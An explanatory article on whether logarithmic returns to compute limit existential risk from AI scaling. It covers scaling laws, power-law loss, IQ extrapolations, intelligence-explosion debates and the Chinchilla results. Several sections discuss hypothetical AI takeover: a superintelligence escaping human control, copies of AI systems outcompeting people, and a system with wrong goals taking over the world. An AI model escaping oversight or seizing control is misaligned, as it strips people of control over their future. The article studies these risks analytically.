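# Logarithmic returns to compute, and whether they limit existential risk from scaling alone

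## What are logarithmic returns to compute?

Returns to compute are the gains in an AI model's performance when its developers use more computation. They are logarithmic when every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to some measure of performance, so that going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much as going from a million to ten million. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve in roughly this way as they grow. Some people conclude that growth alone will never produce a system dangerous enough to threaten humanity's survival. Others reject that inference, and much of the disagreement is about what the word "logarithmic" describes.

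### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10^25. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

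A language model's training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, nearly six orders of magnitude less than the biggest runs of 2025.

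Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. At each point in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that does. The loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. To compute it, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, change the sign, and average over many tokens. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is in bits, which Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI, explains as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to arrive at the answer. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on that token, and a model that gives it one eighth has a loss of 3 bits.

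A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how the loss changes with compute, model size or data. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model before they pay to train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as empirical regularities, which is a weaker claim than the word "law" suggests. They are useful as long as the model's architecture, the mix of data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the evaluation method stay comparable between runs.

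Scaling alone means moving along one such curve. Developers add compute and enlarge the model and its training data to match, while everything on Zhao's list stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns fall off if only the model or only the dataset grows. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), the compute curve therefore runs only through the lowest loss that any configuration achieved at each level of compute. A new architecture or a new stage of training would put developers on a different curve. AI progress involves both moving along curves and switching between them, so a limit on scaling alone would not necessarily limit the field.

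Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as any threat to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to ruin its prospects permanently and drastically. His classification includes cases in which humanity survives but stagnates forever, reaches technological maturity in a bad form that can't be fixed, or reaches it in a good form and then loses everything. The word "prematurely" is necessary because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out some day anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe. A cyberattack that shut a country's hospitals for a month would be a disaster, but it would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

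### The formulas

Write C for compute, S for a score on which higher is better, and L for loss. Logarithmic returns in the strict sense follow

S = a + b log C

where a and b are constants. With logarithms to base 10, b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Read backwards, the formula gives the price of improvement: a gain of ΔS points multiplies the compute by 10^(ΔS/b).

Suppose a model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Gaining 40 points then takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. Most of the added compute goes toward the last 10 points. If the model starts at 1 unit of compute, the first 10 points require 9 more units and the last 10 require 9,000 more.

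The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that the usual charts make this hard to see. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it plotted scores on a mathematics contest against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Logarithmic returns appear as a straight line on such a chart, so a reader used to ordinary axes sees steady progress even though the compute required grows exponentially. Diminishing returns are therefore nothing new in this field, and Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, reserves the phrase for results worse than the known curves predict.

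Those known curves for loss are not logarithms, however. They are power laws:

L = kC^−α

Here k and α (alpha) are positive constants. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−α, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues used this form and reported an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which makes the multiplier about 0.89.

A pure power law sends the loss towards zero as compute grows, and that cannot be right, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their range but remarked that it had to come before zero loss. Later researchers added a floor:

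L = E + kC^−α

E is the irreducible loss, and any loss above it is reducible. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) reports that including this constant improved the fit and that researchers interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. Information theory supports this interpretation because, as *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) explains, a model's expected loss is the entropy of the data plus a term for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Scaling can close this gap but cannot reduce the entropy. Researchers estimate E by fitting the curve rather than observing it directly, and Zhao warns that an error in E can also distort the estimate of the exponent.

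### Why a power law passes for a logarithm

The confusion has a respectable origin. Any power can be rewritten with the natural logarithm, ln: C^−α equals e^(−α ln C). For small x, e^−x is close to 1 − x. So as long as α ln C is small,

C^−α ≈ 1 − α ln C

and the right-hand side loses the same amount with every tenfold increase. Its accuracy depends on how far one goes. The table takes α = 0.05 and gives the fall in loss as a share of the starting loss. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, a floor at half the starting loss.

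| Increase in compute | Logarithmic approximation | Power law | Power law with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11.5% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| 100 times | 23.0% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 times | 34.5% | 29.2% | 14.6% |
| 1 million times | 69.1% | 49.9% | 24.9% |
| 1 billion times | 103.6% | 64.5% | 32.3% |

The logarithmic approximation is good for one tenfold increase in compute. It is poor for a millionfold increase, where it predicts a 69% reduction in loss but the power law gives 50%. For a billionfold increase, it predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible. Calling the returns logarithmic therefore slightly overstates how much scaling reduces loss. Under the power law, each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before: 10.9% of the starting loss, then 9.7%, then 8.6%.

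### Thresholds

A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit. The logarithmic formula reaches any score T, however high, at a finite amount of compute, C = 10^((T − a)/b). Slow returns can therefore make a threshold take longer to reach or make it too expensive, but not impossible. Whether scaling reaches it in practice depends on how far off the threshold is, how much each tenfold increase in compute adds to the score, and how many more of those increases anyone can pay for.

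In the worked example, reaching a threshold 20 points away takes 100 times the present compute, and reaching one 100 points away takes ten billion times. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), also by Ord, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. A hundredfold increase is slightly larger than one of these steps, while a ten-billionfold increase is more than five of them in succession.

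If the loss has a floor E, no amount of compute would deliver an ability that required a loss below it. Any loss above E is still reachable, but with α = 0.05, each halving of the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute. The formula does not show which abilities appear at which loss.

The logarithmic relationship is also only a fit to past measurements. Zhao notes that a fitted line can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good data. Although a logarithm has no ceiling, actual models may stop following one.

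An expensive gain can also be worth having if it crosses a threshold. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* describes a hypothetical $100,000 query that solves an open research problem when a $100 query fails. Logarithmic returns would rule out widespread use at that price, but one success might be enough. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

### The choice of yardstick

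Whether returns look logarithmic depends on what one puts on the vertical axis. Under a pure power law, as the table shows, the loss falls more slowly than a logarithm would have it. Yet the same law, with the same runs behind it, gives exactly logarithmic returns if one plots the logarithm of the loss, since

−log L = α log C − log k

Ord also considers a scale that defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. This growth is very steep, but it is polynomial, whereas strictly logarithmic returns make the required compute grow exponentially with the score. Computer scientists often use the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth to separate tractable problems from intractable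 ones, though Ord adds that the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3.

Ord reads one of Kaplan and colleagues' charts as showing that a millionfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 6 to 3. They measured loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, so a loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−6, or about 1 in 400. A loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. The same improvement therefore halves the loss and raises the typical probability of the right token about twentyfold. We can't tell from the algebra alone which of these measures better reflects what a user would notice.

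Test scores in per cent cannot exceed 100, and they trace an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ord observes that the stretch from about 20% to about 80% often looks straight, and so logarithmic, before the curve flattens. The flattening may only mean that the test has few questions left that the model cannot answer.

Time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes at a stated success rate, avoids that cap. In a February 2026 comment on the forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ord looked at how time horizons grow with inference compute, the compute that a trained model uses while it answers or acts. Judging by eye, he estimated that for some models the early part of the curve grows as roughly the 5th power of compute or higher, which means increasing returns rather than logarithmic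 ones. The same curves scale poorly at higher levels of compute.

In February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute, so the claim covers more than pretraining. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the claim has no exact meaning until someone chooses one. It works as a rule of thumb drawn from the scaling laws, which Altman cites as support.

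He also claimed that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." From this he concluded that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

The two claims are compatible. If S rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute C, and every 10 points multiply some value V by a factor m, then V grows as C^(log m), with the logarithm to base 10. If m is 2, V rises as roughly the 0.3 power of compute, so returns still diminish. If m is 10, V rises in proportion to compute, and if m is 100, it rises as the square. Super-exponential value means that m keeps growing as S rises, so V eventually grows faster than any fixed power of compute, even though S still rises only logarithmically.

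Altman offers no measurements to support the claim about value, and his company depends on the investment that the claim would justify. Ord, who is far less impressed by scaling, says only that real-world impacts may scale much better than the technical metrics do. In the algebra, V can stand for harm as well as benefit. Harm could rise just as steeply with S, hardly rise at all, or stay near zero until S passes some threshold.

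## Why might logarithmic returns limit existential risk?

If AI systems do little harm until they pass some level of ability, slow returns to compute might stop them from ever reaching it. The argument that this will happen has four premises, each depending on a different factual question.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows. | How fast does loss fall with training compute? |
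| 2. Ability follows loss, so it grows slowly too. | Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in ability? |
| 3. A system would need far more ability than today's systems have to threaten humanity's survival. | How do dangerous capabilities respond to compute? |
| 4. Developers will run out of affordable compute before they achieve that gain. | How much more compute can developers add? |

If all four hold, scaling alone will not produce an existentially dangerous system. Whether they hold together comes down to one comparison. If danger begins G points away, each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, and developers can still afford N such increases, scaling alone falls short when

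G / b > N

If each tenfold increase in compute gains 10 points, closing a gap of 100 points takes ten increases, and developers who can afford only four fall far short. If the gap is 50 points and each increase gains 20, the same developers need only two and a half increases and can close it. We therefore can't tell whether slow returns limit the risk without estimating the size of the gap, the gain per tenfold increase, and the number of increases developers can afford. The best evidence concerns premise 1.

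The comparison also treats b as fixed, because scaling alone doesn't change the methods. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could change b. Better algorithms could have the same effect as further tenfold increases in compute, without more hardware, and AI systems that do AI research might find those algorithms faster.

People draw three conclusions from logarithmic returns: intelligence has a practical ceiling, no intelligence explosion will happen, and human defenders can keep pace with a rogue system. You can accept any one of them and reject the others.

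### A ceiling on intelligence

In a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one writer tries to express the ceiling in IQ points, guessing that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so the estimate covers more than scaling alone.

The figure comes from matching two curves. As AI models improve, their chance of success on a given test climbs from below 10% to above 90%, and the author estimates that this takes about one order of magnitude of effective compute on average. Psychologists find a similar S-shaped curve for people's chance of answering an IQ-test question correctly, which typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If both curves measure the same thing, one order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

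Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would then take 18 orders of magnitude. The author expects about five from better processors before they reach the Landauer limit, the physical minimum for the heat ordinary computing gives off, and guesses that better algorithms will add about five more. The remaining eight would have to come from more hardware and electricity, and data centres already use about 1% of electrical power. By this reckoning, even computers using the Sun's whole output would add only 1,000 to 1,500 points, which puts the limit for the Solar System around IQ 2000.

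The author gives an error range of 25 to 100 points per order of magnitude, so reaching IQ 1000 could take 9 to 36 orders. If it takes 9, the ten orders the author expects from processors and algorithms would be enough. Good statistics on IQ also cover only roughly 70 to 145, so an estimate for 1000 extrapolates above that range by more than eleven times its width.

A more direct check gives a lower rate. The TrackingAI project tests AI models on IQ questions that it keeps offline, and the models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author thinks effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so this would mean 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude. The author treats this as a lower bound because models are much better at some kinds of question than others, and a whole-test score hides the difference.

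Commenters objected to the method. One pointed out that test designers drop tests that models have mastered and choose the difficulty of new ones so that they last a while, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. This is a serious problem for an estimate based on the width of those curves. The author replied that a logarithmic scale gives the simplest description of the curves, but that doesn't solve the problem. The author also describes a better experiment, which would measure the curves directly by running a range of AI models on individual IQ questions, but found nobody who had done it properly.

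Another reader doubted the exchange rate because small models trained to imitate larger ones don't seem 30 to 100 IQ points less able. The author agreed that this kind of training disrupts the calculation. A third reader asked what an IQ point is worth, given that the returns to intelligence vary by task, and the author had no firm answer.

The author expects systems in the early 2030s to have an IQ of perhaps 300 to 500, unless AI-driven research or rapid economic growth greatly speeds up progress. They would be strongest in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so produce new training data easily. The author still considers such systems dangerous, arguing that a lead of 100 points would let one side reliably win any contest on terms it chose, and that a system with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its developers got its goals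 wrong. At 50 points per order of magnitude, IQ 250 is three orders above IQ 100, or between one and a half and six given the error range. Someone can therefore accept logarithmic returns, and even a physical ceiling, and still think the danger begins far below that ceiling.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the ceiling much lower, at about the level of a very intelligent person who remembers all of human knowledge. It argues that models need exponentially more data for linear gains, that most of the best text is already in use, and that new knowledge takes slow experiments in the physical world. One commenter replied that scaling laws describe a particular kind of algorithm. People learn from far less data than language models do, with neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second, so there may be a lot of room above the human level. The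 author accepts that systems at or slightly above human level would carry risks, but thinks superintelligent ones would pose a much larger risk.

### What human differences suggest

By the 50-point estimate, the 90-point gap between someone three standard deviations below the average IQ and someone three above it would correspond to almost two orders of magnitude of effective compute. This is odd, because human brains don't differ by anything like that much in size or energy use.

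The AI researcher Beren Millidge described a similar puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022). Scaling laws predict that small differences in a model's size or amount of training data hardly change its loss. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. The number of neurons in human brains varies by less than a factor of two, yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

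Millidge suggests that once loss is close to its floor, small further falls may make many new tasks solvable. If the number of solvable tasks grows exponentially as loss falls, that cancels the logarithm, and ability rises in proportion to model size. Premise 2 would then fail around the human level, where it matters most to the argument.

Millidge's other explanations weaken the premise less. Human differences may be objectively tiny, and look large because test designers leave out tasks that everyone or no one can do. Harmful mutations might add noise to neural signals, which would spoil long chains of reasoning but barely affect object recognition. Fine differences in wiring might act like a better or worse architecture. If mutations or wiring explain most of the variation, scale could improve capability as little as the scaling laws imply, though better methods could still have large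 effects. He guesses that the variation comes from the exponential growth in solvable tasks and the effect of mutations, plus some distortion from the choice of tests. A LessWrong reply to *Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggests that motivation also matters, since a child who thinks about mathematics all day effectively trains on different data from one who thinks about people.

The comparison assumes that brains and language models follow similar scaling laws, but Millidge has since given a reason to doubt that assumption. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), he argues, with some uncertainty, that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data rather than of the model. If so, we have no particular reason to expect a brain that learns from sights, sounds and other people to follow the same curve as a model that learns from text.

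### No intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, questioned this argument in 2018 in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

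His main evidence was chess. The Elo rating system measures a player's strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect 64% of the points. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. If I is the intelligence of the machines that do the designing, it grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

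dI/dt = k log I

After a long time T, the solution grows roughly like T log T. With natural logarithms and k = 1, the derivative of T ln T is ln T + 1, and its logarithm is ln T + ln ln T. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as T grows, so the equation holds more and more closely. When T increases tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, T ln T increases only about 13-fold. Felten doesn't claim to know that machine design follows this rule, but he finds diminishing returns very plausible and thinks that people who predict an explosion have to explain why returns wouldn't diminish.

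Some readers objected that the straight line was an artefact of the Elo scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agrees that one could exponentiate every rating to get a new scale, which he calls ExpElo. It would predict the same results, using the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. On this scale, the same history of chess would show exponential growth. He still prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart.

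That is a fair reason to rank chess players by Elo, but it doesn't show what an extra point of machine intelligence would do in the world. The choice of scale also affects the growth model. If intelligence grows like T ln T on one scale, the same progress grows like T^T on the exponentiated scale, which is faster than any exponential. Whether to call this an explosion depends on what the machines can do at each stage, which neither formula describes.

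Felten also shows how smooth progress can have a sudden effect. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considers an AI system, such as one for image recognition, whose error rate falls steadily. Nobody gains from using it until it makes fewer errors than people do. Its value then jumps, but soon levels off as errors approach zero. Felten takes this levelling off as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. For existential risk, the jump may matter more. Attackers who would use AI only once it beat a human expert might have no use for it for years, then find it very useful after one more small improvement.

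### Evidence from five domains

Chess might be an unusual example. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in five domains. They collected records of performance and computing power and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Domain | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
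|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that linear gains in performance took exponential increases in computing power, and that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in the areas it studied. For weather forecasts up to seven days ahead, the share is at least 73%.

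In some of these domains, the cause of logarithmic returns is clear. If each player in a chess game has ten possible moves per turn, a program must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Language models don't improve by searching a tree of moves or refining a grid, so the resemblance between their scaling laws and the returns in these domains could be partly a coincidence.

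Some rows of the table are more reliable than others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures on computing power for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but ended up with only BP. They calculated the 43-point gain after removing a trend in which the drilling success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 points each year. The gain also can't continue for many tenfold increases in computing, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

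Algorithms also improved over the same decades that computers got faster, so a line fitted to computing power alone probably overstates its effect. Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, pointing to experiments within each field, such as tests in which forecasters give a weather model more computing time. But they also cite a study which estimated that a modern chess program running on a single desktop machine from 1994 would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time.

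Chess programs improved only logarithmically with computing power, but they still reached a level at which humans have almost no chance of winning. By July 2021 the best program was rated 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any human has achieved. Under the standard Elo formula, a human at that record level could expect to score about 2% of the points against it. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a 665-point lead takes less than three orders of magnitude, out of the eight that chess programs gained between 1957 and 2019.

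Chess also has a true ceiling, which is perfect play. Felten cites research that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3600. If that rating is comparable with human ones, the ceiling is about 700 points above the best human player ever.

### Thorstad on the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses these results to argue against the singularity hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that this will cause a radical break in human history.

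The singularity claim is very strong. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. If intelligence instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and Thorstad remarks that such exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about the singularity and still expect enormous change within a generation.

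Several of Thorstad's reasons for doubt have little to do with returns to compute. For example, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. He also argues, relying on Thompson and colleagues, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacities behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

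He challenges opponents to name other measures that show consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has offered a plausible one. Time horizon is now a candidate, at least over the range where Ord saw increasing returns to inference compute.

In a footnote on the scaling laws of deep learning, Thorstad notes that a power law between inputs and loss falls far short of the growth an intelligence explosion would require. On the leading estimates, it even falls short of the proportionality that the philosopher David Chalmers's case depends on. Chalmers assumes that more intelligent machines are always proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. Thorstad adds that most researchers who study scaling laws doubt that current trends will continue, and that under Kaplan and colleagues' laws a shortage of one input can hold back progress. This argument treats loss as a fair measure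 of intelligence, so it holds only if premise 2 does.

Both sides cite the history of population growth. In a comment on CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that most measures of human output have grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 1%. Thorstad points out that growth then slowed, although a well-known model from 1960 had projected that hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Rapid growth can happen, but its past record is a poor guide to how long it will last.

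Thorstad challenges an argument for existential risk that he attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their scenario, self-improvement quickly produces a superintelligence, which gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and probably has goals that conflict with human survival. Without explosive growth, competitors have time to catch up and people have time to respond. There is also less reason to think the system would have powers that nobody could resist.

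Thorstad does not claim to have refuted every argument for existential risk from AI. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he welcomes arguments for the risk that don't depend on a singularity, such as Joe Carlsmith's (2021). But he thinks their proponents have more to prove. They must explain how one system could come to dominate while others are close behind it, and how skills such as hacking or persuasion could lead to extinction or something equally final. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Proponents must also explain why people should act now if the danger is distant, instead of leaving it to later generations who will know more. This last demand has less force if progress is steady but quick. Logarithmic returns to exponentially growing compute produce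 a constant gain every year, and a few years of such gains might be enough to make AI dangerous.

Other critics say Thorstad looks at the wrong quantity. In the comments on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing his paper, one reader argues that the amount of intellectual work AI systems do may matter more than how intelligent each system is. If that work becomes cheap enough, AI systems could do orders of magnitude more of it than humans do, even if no single system were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

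### Whether defenders can keep pace

Logarithmic returns might also help people survive a dangerous system once it exists. In a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, one commenter imagined a superintelligence that escapes human control. If its real-world usefulness grows only as the logarithm of its scale, it will be only somewhat more capable than the last version that people trusted. Human forces, mostly militaries, could run that trusted version on far more hardware and would have most of the weapons, so the commenter expects them to win.

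However, logarithmic returns also shrink the defenders' advantage. Suppose they hold 99% of the world's compute and the rogue system has 1%. If each side puts all its compute into a single model, the defenders' 99-fold advantage amounts to just under two tenfold increases, or about 20 points at 10 points each. A rogue system with methods a hundred times as efficient as the defenders' would cancel that lead.

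The defenders do better if they run many copies of a model. The number of copies rises in proportion to hardware, so they would have 99 for every one on the other side. The commenter seems to have something like this in mind, since the argument relies on the defenders' resources making up for their weaker version. But if numbers can make up for quality, many copies of a fairly ordinary system could also threaten people with few AI systems on their side, or none they can trust.

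It is a large assumption that the older version can be trusted. It may have the same flaw that led the new one to turn on its operators, in which case more copies of it would make things worse. Attack may also be easier than defence, since someone who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect everyone. The defenders also have to keep control of their computers during a conflict with a system that may be very good at breaking into them. The commenter also concedes that the evidence for diminishing returns covers only current algorithms.

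### How able would a dangerous system have to be?

Premise 3 is the least secure of the four. Chalmers discusses machines that are at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, two other writers on the intelligence explosion, set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Both accounts describe what an explosion would produce, and it doesn't follow that anything less would be safe.

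Large numbers of less capable systems might be enough to pose an existential risk. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative post from an AI safety organisation, assumes much lower returns to intelligence than the LessWrong estimate but still reaches an alarming result. Its author guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. If one of those standard deviations is comparable to one of IQ, the gain is 18 points, compared with 50 in the LessWrong estimate. But the same increase also allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast.

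The calculation starts when AI systems can do all of an AI company's research. The author supposes the company can then run 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher in the field and 50 times as fast. That amounts to a million top researchers. Six more orders of magnitude would give about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. They would do the work of four billion people, and each would be about six standard deviations above the best humans. The author expects such a workforce to outcompete the rest of the world at any mainly intellectual task and thinks people probably couldn't control it.

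The exchange rate between compute and ability is shaky. It relies partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with an estimated 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. The author also estimates two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude from the correlation between human brain size and IQ. Also, the six extra orders of magnitude come from AI systems that speed up their own development, which scaling alone excludes. The initial million researchers don't depend on either guess. They require only a system that matches the best humans and enough hardware to run 20,000 copies of it at high speed.

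One of Felten's readers had made a similar point about chess programs in the comments at CITP, asking why progress would not be explosive if machines stopped "growing up" and started "growing out". Felten answered that people could already make as many near-perfect chess players as they liked, but had no reason to, because it would make little difference to human life. He was right about chess, but the reader replied that a machine that was very good at picking stocks would be a different matter.

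The number of copies of an AI system that can run grows in proportion to hardware, not logarithmically, so ten times the hardware runs ten times as many copies. Their combined output will grow more slowly than their number, since they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. But even if output grew only as the square root of the number of copies, a millionfold increase in hardware would multiply it by a thousand. Under logarithmic returns, the same increase would add a fixed amount of output for each of its six tenfold steps.

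Running many copies of a model helps a great deal with a task that each copy can occasionally do, but not with one that no copy can do. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of the same model probably share many blind spots, so their attempts would not be fully independent. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the attempt is a computer program that either runs or doesn't, and hard when it is a long-term political strategy.

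Thorstad's demand for a mechanism applies to all of these systems. To kill everyone, four billion tireless researchers would still need factories, laboratories or human helpers. Redwood Research's author estimates about even odds that they would achieve, within a year, technology as transformative as the ability to build objects atom by atom, but offers little evidence for the figure. Under Bostrom's definition, however, a permanent loss of control over humanity's future could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. To take that control, AI systems would have to outperform the people who now run governments, companies and armies, though with large enough numbers they might need to be only slightly better at running them.

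## How fast does loss fall with training compute?

Premise 1 comes from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues, a team mostly at OpenAI, published in 2020. They trained language models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that encode vocabulary and word position. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

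On a log-log plot, the loss of the best model at each level of compute fell along a nearly straight line over about eight orders of magnitude of compute. The line's slope gives an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the line, and their own formulas implied that it would break. Their recipe puts most new compute into bigger models, so the amount of training text grows slowly, roughly as C^0.26, where C is compute. Another of their formulas gives the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows. With text growing this slowly, that limit falls only as C^−0.03, while the compute line falls as C^−0.05, so the line must eventually drop below the limit. They estimated that the two cross at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, though they thought the compute figure could be wrong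 by a factor of ten either way.

The biggest runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times that much compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.32 nats, far below the 1.7 at which it should already have failed. The estimate that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute describes the small models of 2020 and isn't a reliable guide to current ones.

### Dividing compute between model and text

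Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that Kaplan and colleagues had misjudged how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, to a little over three times their original size.

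Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models. Partway through a long run the adjustments are still large, so the loss is higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short training look worse than it was and distorted the advice on how to divide compute.

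Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recipes by training two models with 10^21 FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues' recipe gives, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size their own gives. The smaller model did better. They then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from more than four times as much text. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of writing.

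They also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

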